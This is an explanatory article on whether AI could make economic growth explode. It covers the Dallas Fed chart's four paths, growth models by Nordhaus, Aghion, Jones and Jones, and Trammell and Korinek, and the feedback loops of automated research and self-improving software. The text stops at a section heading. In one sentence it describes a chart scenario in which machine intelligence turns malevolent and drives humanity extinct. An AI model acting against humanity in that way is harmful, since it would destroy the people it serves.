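# Singularity scenarios in models of economic growth, and how much evidence supports them

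## What is an economic singularity, and what did the Dallas Fed chart show?

An economic singularity is a hypothetical acceleration of economic growth, caused by artificial intelligence (AI), so sharp that past experience no longer helps predict future output and living standards. Economists use the term loosely for any runaway acceleration, and strictly for a model in which output becomes infinite at a definite date. The idea began with mathematicians and computer scientists. Since the mid-2010s, some economists have modeled it with the standard equations of growth theory, mostly to find out which assumptions produce it.

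Many people learned of economic singularities through one chart. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, a June 2025 article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, plotted US gross domestic product (GDP) per capita from 1870 to 2024 and then four paths to 2050. Both work in the research department of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, but a notice under the article says the views are their own and not those of the Dallas Fed or the Federal Reserve System. The name "Dallas Fed chart" therefore suggests more official backing than the chart had. It still spread widely. According to Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared it, the Financial Times cited it, and Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank built a client note around it.

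### The four paths

The orange line shows GDP per capita continuing to grow at about 1.9% a year, as it has since 1870, with AI as just the latest technology to sustain that growth. The green line adds a modest AI boost of 0.3 percentage points a year for ten years, which Wynne and Derr considered more reasonable than the two extremes, shown in red and purple. The red line represents a scenario in which machines grow smarter at an increasing rate until they can produce everything and scarcity ends, a state often called post-scarcity. In the purple line's scenario, machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, turns malevolent and drives humanity extinct.

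Wynne and Derr labelled the red and purple lines "hypothetical" and saw "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They describe no equation or estimate behind the lines. In *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, Richey, a political scientist at Georgia State University, objected mainly that the lines rest on no model or regression and are "simply drawn narrative arcs". He describes them as breaking away from the trend just after 2027, a date for which Wynne and Derr offer no argument. He is right about where the lines came from, but economists have derived paths much like the red one from explicit equations.

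The purple line's drop to zero is odder, because GDP per capita is output divided by population, which is undefined when nobody is left. Before then it could even rise, if machines kept producing while the population shrank. The drop is best read as a symbol for catastrophe.

The red line's shape matters more than its height. Huxiu's *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site and a weak source, describes the line as rising towards about $500,000 per person. If US GDP per capita was roughly $85,000 in 2024, reaching $500,000 by 2050 would take steady growth of about 7% a year. Japan grew at roughly that rate after the Second World War, when its economy at least doubled every decade. In a true singularity, GDP per person would pass $500,000 without slowing down.

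The chart also has no path on which AI turns out to be "a damp squib" with negligible gains, an omission Reid pointed out, according to Moneywise. It shows nothing between a small bump and a vertical line, although much of the current debate is about growth in that range. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026), two economists who describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, take growth of 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They were answering people in the AI industry who expect 10% or far more.

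### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic charts

GDP per capita is a country's yearly output of goods and services, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. Its growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. It is easy to confuse with output per worker, which leaves out people without jobs, and output per hour, usually called labor productivity, which also accounts for how long people work. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts growth in US output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its pace in the boom of 1995 to 2004. That figure is not directly comparable to the 1.9% on the chart, because GDP per capita also changes when more people take jobs or when workers put in longer hours.

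Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, with each year's increase larger than the last because it is a percentage of a larger base. At 1.9% a year from 1870 to 2024, output per person multiplies about 18 times. In constant dollars, the annual increase goes from about $90 per person at the start of that period to about $1,600 at the end. On a chart with a linear scale, output seems to take off in recent decades, even though the growth rate never changed. An upward-sweeping curve is therefore not a sign of a singularity. The dispute is over whether the growth rate itself will rise and keep rising.

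A logarithmic chart makes that visible. On its vertical axis equal distances stand for equal multiples, so that the step from $10,000 to $20,000 is as tall as the step from $40,000 to $80,000. Constant growth then appears as a straight line whose steepness is the growth rate, and accelerating growth bends upward. (There is no zero on such an axis, so an extinction line would have to fall off the bottom.)

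In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak converts growth rates into doubling times, which are easier to picture. An economy growing 2% a year doubles in 35 years, about once in a working life. At 10% it doubles in a little over seven years, and at 30% in about two years and eight months. From 2024 to 2050, output would multiply by about 1.7 at 2% growth, 12 at 10% and 900 at 30%.

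Some people defend the higher figures. Moll and Imas cite predictions of 10% to 15% a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and 30% or more by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year, but for total world output, which grows faster than output per person when population is rising.

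### The arithmetic of the modest path

In Wynne and Derr's preferred scenario, growth in output per person rises from 1.9% to 2.2% a year for ten years, then returns to 1.9%. Ten years of growth at 1.9% multiplies output per person by 1.207, while ten years at 2.2% multiplies it by 1.243, which is 3% higher. The gap stays at 3% after the decade ends, so the 2050 figure is the same whichever year the boost begins, as long as it ends by then. With steady 1.9% growth, output per person would rise from $85,000 in 2024 to about $139,000 in 2050 at constant prices. Three percent of that is a little over $4,000, consistent with Wynne and Derr's "few thousand dollars".

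The calculation treats a 0.3-point boost to productivity growth as an equal boost to growth in GDP per capita, which is what the chart shows. This implicitly assumes that AI leaves the hours worked per person unchanged. If people responded to AI by working less, or lost their jobs to it, GDP per capita would gain less than productivity.

The boost is the low end of a range from economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which runs from 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points a year with a median of 1.5. By the same calculation, the median boost would leave output per person about 16%, or some $22,000, above trend in 2050. The largest boost would leave it about 34%, or $47,000, above trend. These gains would be very large, several times what Wynne and Derr drew, but growth would still return to its old rate after one decade.

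The article and its chart differ slightly on the size of the boost. Adding 0.3 points to 1.9% gives 2.2%, but Thornhill's Financial Times column on the chart, *Who's right about AI*, gave the boosted rate as 2.1% for ten years, and Richey also described a rise of 0.2 points. Moneywise printed both a rise from 1.9% to 2.1% and a boost of 0.3 points in the same sentence, which cannot both be exact. Rounding might explain the difference if the trend is slightly under 1.9% and the boost slightly under 0.3 points. With a boost of 0.2 points, the gap in 2050 shrinks to about 2%, or $2,700, close to the $2,900 that Moneywise gives without showing its method. The gap is a few thousand dollars either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

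### Three shapes of growth

The red line could represent either of two kinds of growth explosion. The standard terms for them, "Type I" and "Type II", come from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every moment, so output becomes enormous but never infinite. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Only Type II is a singularity in the mathematical sense, like that of 1/*x* at *x* = 0.

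Suppose three economies all begin with 2% growth, compounding continuously. In the first, the growth rate never changes. In the second, it doubles every 25 years, to 4%, then 8%, and so on. In the third, it doubles each time output doubles, so it depends on the size of the economy rather than on time. The third economy takes 25 years to double for the first time. By then it is growing at 4%, so the next doubling takes 12.5 years, and the one after that takes 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, because 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … adds up to 50. Output after *t* years is *Y*₀ / (1 − *g*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *g*₀ is the starting growth rate. The denominator reaches zero when *t* = 1/*g*₀, which is year 50 for a starting rate of 2%.

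| Years from the start | Constant 2% growth | Growth rate doubles every 25 years (Type I) | Growth rate doubles with output (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 8.7 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 | about 50,000 | no value |

*Output as a multiple of its starting level.*

The two explosive economies are nearly indistinguishable for the first 25 years, and after ten years neither is far from the constant one. It would therefore be hard to tell from early data on an acceleration which kind it was.

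A singularity does not require the growth rate to depend on size as strongly as it does in the third economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that output reaches infinity in finite time whenever the growth rate rises with the level of the growing quantity raised to any positive power. A smaller power delays the date, from 50 years away with a power of one, as in the table, to 500 years away with a power of one tenth. An economy can therefore have a singularity in this technical sense without anyone alive today noticing anything unusual.

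No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. When a model predicts infinite output at some date, its equations no longer describe the world at that point, and some limit that the modeller left out, such as energy or land, must restrain growth sooner. The model is still informative about the period before the limit binds, including how much the economy could grow.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the economic models of advanced AI. Besides the two explosions, an earlier version of the review lists two less dramatic outcomes, a fall in the growth rate and a permanent step up to a higher constant rate. Its example of such a step is the Industrial Revolution, which took world growth from near zero to over 2% a year. Another one-off step, for example from 2% to 5%, would transform living standards within a generation without a singularity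 of either type.

### From von Neumann to growth theory

The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In a tribute published after his death, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential Singularity in the history of the race". They were not discussing economic output, or intelligent machines in particular. Intelligent machines entered the discussion in 1965, when the mathematician Irving Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, which would then design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make.

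The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge took up the idea in 1993, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did so in 2005, giving a date of around 2045. They may have meant different events. Aghion, Jones and Jones read Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil as predicting a Type I, in which the date marks only the start of a new era of rising growth. People still use the term in the looser sense. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* quotes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, writing in July 2026 of "the foothills of the singularity".

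Good's argument concerns intelligence, and extending it to economic output requires further assumptions. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of computer science and economics, was an early sceptic of that extension. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, Simon expected computers to become able to do anything a person can do, but he expected productivity to rise without any great acceleration. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, thought these expectations hard to reconcile, because productivity ought to accelerate greatly if computers really could do everything. But Nordhaus also recognized that faster computing alone does not guarantee this acceleration, because the economy "does not run on bits alone". People need physical goods such as food, and making them takes labor, energy and materials as well as information.

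On this analysis, unbounded growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity is 2, firms raise the number of machines per worker by about 20%, and machines take a growing share of their spending. If it is 0.5, the ratio rises by only about 5%, and spending shifts toward workers even though it was the machines that improved. When the elasticity is above one, production can rely more and more on whichever input is improving fastest. When it is below one, production needs every input, and the slowest to improve limits total output. Nordhaus concluded that unbounded growth can arise only if the elasticity between information and other inputs is above one. Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity between capital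 and labor as a whole at no more than one.

Two other measures help show how such substitution affects an economy. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and land, currently around a third. The rest, the labor share, goes to people for their work. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the capital share should rise. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year in which labor grows by 1% and capital by 3%. With a capital share of one third, the added labor accounts for about 0.7 points of growth and the added capital for 1 point, and the remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. That remainder includes the effects of better technology and better management, as well as any measurement errors. A forecast of how much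 AI will add to TFP can understate how much it will add to GDP per capita, because higher productivity can also lead firms to invest in more machines.

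## How can replacing workers with machines make growth accelerate?

The standard model of economic growth has two inputs, capital and labor. Capital means the things people make in order to produce other things, such as machines, buildings and software. Output is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the capital stock and *L* is the number of workers. Each year the economy saves a fixed share *s* of its output and turns it into new capital, and people consume the rest. A fraction *δ* of the existing capital wears out, so *K* grows by *sY* − *δK* a year. Whether machines can make growth accelerate depends on how much one more machine adds to output when the number of workers stays the same.

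### Growth with a fixed workforce

Suppose an economy with a fixed workforce and fixed technology produces 100 units a year from a capital stock of 300. It saves a quarter of its output (25 units) and loses 5% of its capital (15 units) to depreciation, so capital grows by 10 units, or 3.3%. If the capital share is one third, output grows only a third as fast, by 1.1%, because the new machines have no new workers to run them. Depreciation therefore grows faster than saving, and growth fades as the capital stock approaches five times yearly output, when replacing worn-out capital uses up all saving. Output levels off about 29% above where it started, and a higher saving rate would raise that limit but not remove it.

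Rich countries have avoided the ceiling because technology has made workers more productive, by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek. When each worker can do the work of two, twice as many machines are useful, so capital and output can keep growing together.

### What happens when only the machines improve

Nordhaus worked out the opposite case, in which workers stay as they are and machines get better. In this model *A* is the productivity of capital, which rises at a constant rate *h*, so *AK* measures machinery by what it can do. The capital is information capital, such as computers and software, and "labor" is a catch-all for every other input. Output then grows as follows, with α standing for the capital share:

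growth of output = α × (*h* + growth of *K*) + (1 − α) × growth of *L*

The equation looks harmless, but α changes as machines improve, and the elasticity of substitution determines which way it goes.

With an elasticity below one, α falls towards zero. Because workers are the scarce input, growth in output per worker slows towards zero however fast the machines improve. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an initial capital share of one third, even infinitely productive machines would raise output by only 50%.

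At an elasticity of exactly one, α never changes and growth does not accelerate. Output per worker settles at a constant growth rate of *h* × α/(1 − α), which is 5% a year if α is one third and machines improve by 10% a year. At that rate, living standards would double every 14 years.

Above one, α rises towards 100%. Eventually the workers' contribution is negligible next to the machines', and output becomes proportional to *AK*. An extra 10% of capital then yields almost 10% more output, so the diminishing returns that halted growth in the first example disappear. Because capital is made from output, better machines also speed up the making of machines. With *A* scaled so that *Y* = *AK*, the growth rate approaches *h* + *sA* − *δ*. The term *sA* doubles whenever *A* doubles, which takes about seven years if *h* is 10%, so growth accelerates in a Type I explosion.

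Nordhaus found the result surprising enough to check it with a simulation. In the simulation, the number of workers is constant, machine productivity rises by 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. After about 70 years, growth is too fast to fit on the chart. The economist Robin Hanson observed in *Failed Singularity Model* that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Growth accelerates entirely because the economy shifts towards the input that is improving.

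The 70-year delay is due in large part to an elasticity only slightly above one. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time the capital share reaches 80%. For the share to rise that far from one third, effective machinery per worker has to increase about 33,000-fold. With an elasticity of 2, a 64-fold increase would be enough. The delay would also be much longer if machines improved more slowly than the 10% rate, which Nordhaus assumed for illustration. Nordhaus tested the model's predictions against US data and concluded that the singularity is not near.

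Wages rise too, by 200% a year in year 80 of the simulation, even as the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. This is possible because output grows faster than the workers' share falls. If output grows 1,000-fold while that share falls from two thirds to 1%, total wages still grow 15-fold. Workers gain because machines in this model are good but imperfect substitutes for them, so adding machines makes each worker more valuable.

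Easy substitution has a much weaker effect in consumption than in production. Nordhaus showed that if consumers shift their spending towards digital goods as these get cheaper, overall growth rises towards the growth rate of the digital sector but doesn't exceed it. Buying more digital goods doesn't add to the capital that produces them. Only substitution in production sets off the feedback in which higher output leads to more capital, which raises output again.

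### From some tasks to all of them

Economists can also model automation task by task. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, starts from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which a task is automated when a machine can do it in place of a worker. Long-run growth in output per worker is *g*/(1 − α), where *g* is TFP growth and α reflects how large and important the automated tasks are. Output per worker grows faster than TFP because higher productivity raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output further. With *g* at 1%, growth is 1.5% a year if α is one third, 2% if it is one half and 10% if it is nine tenths.

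Growth and the capital share should therefore have climbed throughout two centuries of automation, but both were fairly stable in the twentieth-century United States. To match this, Aghion, Jones and Jones lower the elasticity of substitution between tasks to less than one, so that production needs every task. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth settles at 2% and the capital share at around one third, even though the automated share of tasks approaches 100%.

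Growth can therefore stay ordinary when almost everything is automated, but the model behaves very differently when everything is. Nordhaus gives the example of an aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

Once machines can do every task, production no longer needs labor, and output is *AK*, where *K* is the capital stock and *A* is output per unit of capital. Without technical progress, the economy grows at a constant rate of *sA* − *δ*, where *s* is the saving rate and *δ* is the depreciation rate. If people save 25% of output, yearly output equals the capital stock and 5% of capital wears out each year, the economy grows by 20% a year indefinitely. Aghion, Jones and Jones show that ongoing technical progress produces a Type I explosion, because growth speeds up as *A* rises.

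Such an economy would need unusually little capital. If the capital stock is instead three times yearly output, a round number for a rich economy today, growth is only 3.3%. The stagnating economy at the start of the section had the same figures, and its capital also grew by 3.3% in the first year. But its output grew only a third as fast as its capital, and the effect faded. Under full automation, output grows as fast as capital every year, because the economy can also build the workers for the new machines.

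| Share of output saved | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 25% | 1/3 | 3.3% | 21 years |
| 50% | 1/3 | 11.7% | 6 years |
| 80% | 1/3 | 21.7% | 3 years |

*Growth under full automation without technical progress, with 5% depreciation and continuous compounding.*

Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee explosive growth. At today's saving rate and with today's mix of capital, it might produce something closer to a long economic boom. Technical progress would make growth accelerate, though slowly at first. If machines also improved by 2% a year, growth in the 3.3% case would start at 5.3% and reach about 14% after 35 years and 31% after 70.

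### How fast machines can build machines

Trammell and Korinek interpret *A* in a fully automated economy as the number of machines that one machine can build per year. That number matters less in today's economy because there soon aren't enough people to operate extra machines. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes the move to full automation as shifting the bottleneck on growth from human thinking to physical capital.

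Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used the US government's input-output tables to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the cognitive work people do.) The tables record how much steel, electricity, machinery and other inputs each industry needs from the others. A method that goes back to von Neumann uses such tables to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could expand if it put its output back into production. Binder found that a fully automated economy using American production methods of 2017 could double its physical output roughly every year. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively reached a similar figure in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), where they suggest that robots able to build more robots might double in number on the order of once a year. The most recent doubling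 of the world's robots took six years.

Binder's technical post, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time:

| What the calculation includes | Today's operating hours | Round-the-clock shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor, all output reinvested | 14 | 10 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 |
| Plus delivery and construction delays | 18 | 14 |
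| Plus consumption by people | 36 | 26 |

*Doubling time of physical output, in months. Each row also includes the items above it.*

The cost of robots matters little here because it would be small next to the value of what they produce. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the doubling time at today's operating hours would rise from 15 months to about 25. Consumption affects the doubling time more than any physical obstacle in the table does.

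Binder's growth rates are far above the 3.3% in the earlier example for two reasons. First, an automated economy could reinvest much more of its output. Today's economy consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out capital. Second, an automated economy would make different things. In the fastest-growing version, construction and machinery account for about 37% of output, compared with 6% now.

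Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP, because machine-made goods would become so cheap that today's prices would be meaningless as weights. The figures are therefore a limited guide to living standards, since GDP per capita would not necessarily double when the output of steel, factories and robots did. Rapid growth would also take time to begin, because the economy has few robots today and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first. The calculation assumes full automation, so it supports a claim about how fast such an economy could grow but provides no evidence that one is coming.

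### How robust is the result?

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions, even if people still did all the research. They make exceptions for an economy that saves almost nothing and for one whose machines reproduce very slowly. The 3.3% case leans towards the second exception. They also expect firms to work hard at improving machines once machines no longer need people, because each improvement would benefit the whole economy. If *A* rises, growth becomes faster than exponential, with the number of robots doubling in one year, tripling in the next, and so on.

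People might save less as they grew richer, which would slow the process, but the return on saving would also be rising. Trammell and Korinek show that saving cannot fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration unless people become much less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

A fixed input such as land has a stronger effect. If its owners always receive 5% of income, which is about the upper end of what natural resources earn today, growth stops accelerating and settles at a constant rate of *g*/(1 − α), as in Zeira's model, with capital's share now at 95%. TFP growth of 1% a year would then give output growth of 20%, compared with 1.5% when the capital share is one third. If land or materials were instead so hard to replace that their share kept rising, they would eventually stop growth.

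Automation could also be limited to the factories that make machines, while people still help produce everything consumers buy. Capital would still multiply rapidly, but consumption would grow more slowly. If the capital share in consumer goods is one third and capital grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by 6.7%. The labor share in that sector stays at two thirds, so a stable labor share would not by itself rule out rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it requires an elasticity of exactly one in making consumer goods.

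Trammell and Korinek's most far-reaching argument does not require a breakthrough in AI. Suppose engineers can already build a robot that does any job, but it costs too much to be worth using. If ordinary technical progress keeps raising wages while the robot's cost in goods stays the same, hiring people will eventually cost more than building robots. The economy can then add workers by manufacturing them. They infer that rapid growth is likely to arrive eventually, whether or not today's statistics show signs of it. The inference assumes that such a robot is possible at some finite cost and that wages keep rising, and it does not establish when rapid growth would begin.

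Wages after full automation are much harder to predict than growth. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, the wage increases in Nordhaus's simulation disappear, and pay stagnates or rises only as fast as workers' own productivity. Pay can even fall when robots become a better investment than the tools and equipment people use, because owners move their capital into robots and the remaining workers have fewer tools and less equipment.

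### Runaway growth from data and capital

In all these models, machines either improve at an assumed rate or do not improve at all. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), they improve as a by-product of economic activity. Performing a task generates data that make machines better at that task, though each additional batch of data helps less than the one before. Firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people, so as data accumulate, machines get better at the tasks they already do and take on new ones.

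Growth leads to a singularity when capital and data accumulate together. More capital means more output, more output means more data, more data raise *A*, and a higher *A* makes capital grow faster. If data accumulate but the stock of machines is fixed, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades. Automation continues, but the share of tasks left to people shrinks slowly, and some tasks stay with people for a long time because machines remain too expensive for them. If capital accumulates without new data, *A* is fixed, as in the examples above, and growth is steady at best.

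The mathematics is simple if people save a constant share, *s*, of output. Farboodi and colleagues prove that machine productivity, *A*, eventually rises in line with *Y*<sup>ω</sup>, a positive power of output. Capital grows at the rate *sA* − *δ*, where *δ* is the depreciation rate, so growth also rises with a positive power of output, which is the condition for a Type II explosion. Nordhaus's model gives only a Type I explosion.

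The date of the singularity depends heavily on ω. Assume again that people save 25%, that 5% of capital wears out and that the capital stock starts at three times output. If ω is 0.1, output must grow about a thousandfold to double the productivity of machines, and the singularity is about 165 years away. If ω is 0.5, output only has to quadruple, and the singularity is 18 years away. Farboodi and colleagues prove that such a date exists but do not estimate it.

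Their result also implies that runaway growth later is compatible with an elasticity of substitution between machines and labor below one today. In Nordhaus's model, a singularity required an elasticity above one. In the data model, machines and people can be poor substitutes in the economy as a whole because they do different tasks and production needs all the tasks. But either can do the job within each task, and machines take over one task after another as data accumulate.

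Workers fare worse than in Nordhaus's simulation because their wages stagnate in the long run while output explodes. By doing their jobs, they generate the data that train the machines that replace them. These results assume that old data never lose their value and that enough data will eventually make machines productive at every task, including those they now do very badly.

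## Can automated research make growth explode?

Machines could also do research, which would speed up technical progress. Growth theory treats research as the main source of long-run growth because many people can use one idea at once. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every tractor factory in the world can use the same engine design. A country can double its output by doubling its factories and workers while using the same designs. If it also doubles its stock of useful ideas, output more than doubles.

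Economists call this increasing returns. Until now the number of people has limited its effect, because research needs researchers and an economy cannot manufacture them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* shows that fully automating research would remove that limit. The economy could then produce every input to research, and increasing returns could lead to a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Whether this happens depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

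### Why steady growth takes ever more researchers

The usual equation for producing ideas goes back to a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *E*<sup>λ</sup> / *A*<sup>β</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology (measured by TFP), *E* is research effort (such as the number of researchers), and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly discoveries respond to effort. It is normally one or less, because people working on similar problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. Doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve if β is 1, and cuts it to an eighth if β is 3.

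For technology to grow at a constant rate, *E*<sup>λ</sup> has to rise as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>, which means that:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

If λ is 1 and β is 3, sustaining growth of 1.5% a year requires 4.5% more researchers every year. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would halve in about 22 years and keep falling.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much harder research has become. For the US economy as a whole, it divides TFP growth in each decade by an estimate of the number of researchers. That estimate is spending on research and other intellectual property divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth fell by somewhat less than half. Growth per researcher, which the paper calls research productivity, therefore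 fell by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

National figures could show research productivity falling even if it stayed constant within each product line, because the extra researchers could be spread over more products. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and found declines almost everywhere, though one of two measures for cotton was an exception. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the firms in their sample. Part of the decline may be due to established firms doing more research to defend their market position than to find new ideas. In that case, β would be lower than it looks.

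The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips fell by about 7% a year, faster than the 5% for the whole economy. Diminishing returns are still much weaker for chips, because the technology advanced much further in the same time. Dividing the 7% decline by 35% growth gives a β of 0.2 for chips, while dividing 5% by TFP growth of 1.5% gives a β above 3 for the whole economy. The detailed estimate for the whole economy is 3.4 in the working paper, and later work often uses 3.1, from the published version by Bloom and colleagues (2020). All these figures are estimates of β if λ is 1, and of β/λ if λ is lower.

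### Putting machines to work in research

Aghion, Jones and Jones treat research as a set of tasks, as they do production. If research needs every task and machines take over some tasks in a single wave, technology gets a boost but long-run growth returns to its old rate, because people are still needed for the rest. If machines instead take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth settles at a higher rate. A fixed number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more researchers. AI could therefore make up for a shrinking supply of researchers without making growth explode.

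An explosion becomes possible before machines do everything if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one instead of below one. In the simplest version of the condition that Aghion, Jones and Jones derive, growth explodes when

*f* / (β × labor share) > 1

where *f* is the share of research tasks that machines do. The labor share appears because of the investment multiplier from Zeira's model, which is stronger when the labor share is low.

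With a β of 3.1 and a labor share of two thirds, the left side is only 0.48 when machines do all research. It would exceed one only if machines also took over enough production to bring the labor share below one third. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating research would speed up a transformation of growth but may not produce one on its own.

AI might face a different β from people. One reason research gets harder is that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, and an AI that can absorb far more of the literature than any person might avoid this problem. But if research gets harder because the easiest discoveries have already been made, AI would face the same difficulty as people. Aghion, Jones and Jones compare this to fishing, where better fishermen "wouldn't change what is in the pond".

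### When software improves itself

AI research differs from most research in that its results can directly increase the number of researchers. Suppose AI can do everything that people do to improve AI software, and let *A* now stand for software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Research effort is then computing power times *A*, as Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into the equation for ideas gives:

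growth rate of *A* = *c* × (computing power)<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>

If computing power stays fixed, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the output of research by 2<sup>λ</sup> because there are more AI researchers, and divides it by 2<sup>β</sup> because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Growth accelerates if the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to software research or *r*, is above one, and fades if it is below one.

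The table shows what happens if λ is 0.6 and efficiency takes 12 months to double for the first time.

| β | *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | infinite after 5.3 years |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 11.2 months | 9.1 months | infinite after 15 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | steady exponential growth |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 18 months | 63 months | growth fades |

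*Growth in software efficiency when AI does all software research and computing power is fixed.*

In the last row, AI does all the research and improves itself indefinitely, yet each doubling takes about 50% longer than the one before. Irving Good overlooked this case when he wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point, that full automation creates a feedback loop but diminishing returns may still outweigh it.

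The model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. Ord notes that it may understate what is possible, since AI could also make its successors smarter. But he argues that such equations make a true singularity look easier to reach than it is, because they assume that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can start work. If that cycle can never take less than, say, a month, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

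A true singularity requires the cycles to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total time is finite. Halving each time is fast enough, as with the doubling times in a Type II explosion. But if the cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles can shrink indefinitely. Rewriting the instructions and tools around an existing model may take seconds, but improving the main training run takes months and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

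Ord therefore considers a different path plausible. Progress accelerates while AI shortens the research cycle, settles at a faster exponential rate once the cycle can get no shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. The early part of that path could look like the start of a singularity. If monthly progress rose from 10% to 20% and then to 30%, growth would be accelerating, but continuing that pattern would never produce an infinite value.

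### From better software to a bigger economy

Software efficiency could explode without causing an explosion in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most economic work requires. Narrow capabilities alone can sustain the software loop. AI might improve rapidly at optimizing code, where a computer can quickly check each result, and much more slowly at work that is harder to check or has little training data.

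The software loop could also produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of running an AI system, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the system would become only twice as efficient. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

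Other feedback loops run through hardware. AI could design better chips, and revenue from AI could pay for more chips. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organization Forethought judged how likely each loop was to sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI research is automated. It put the chance at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are qualitative judgments, and the piece refers readers to forthcoming mathematical work for the underlying theory.

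### A model with four connected sectors

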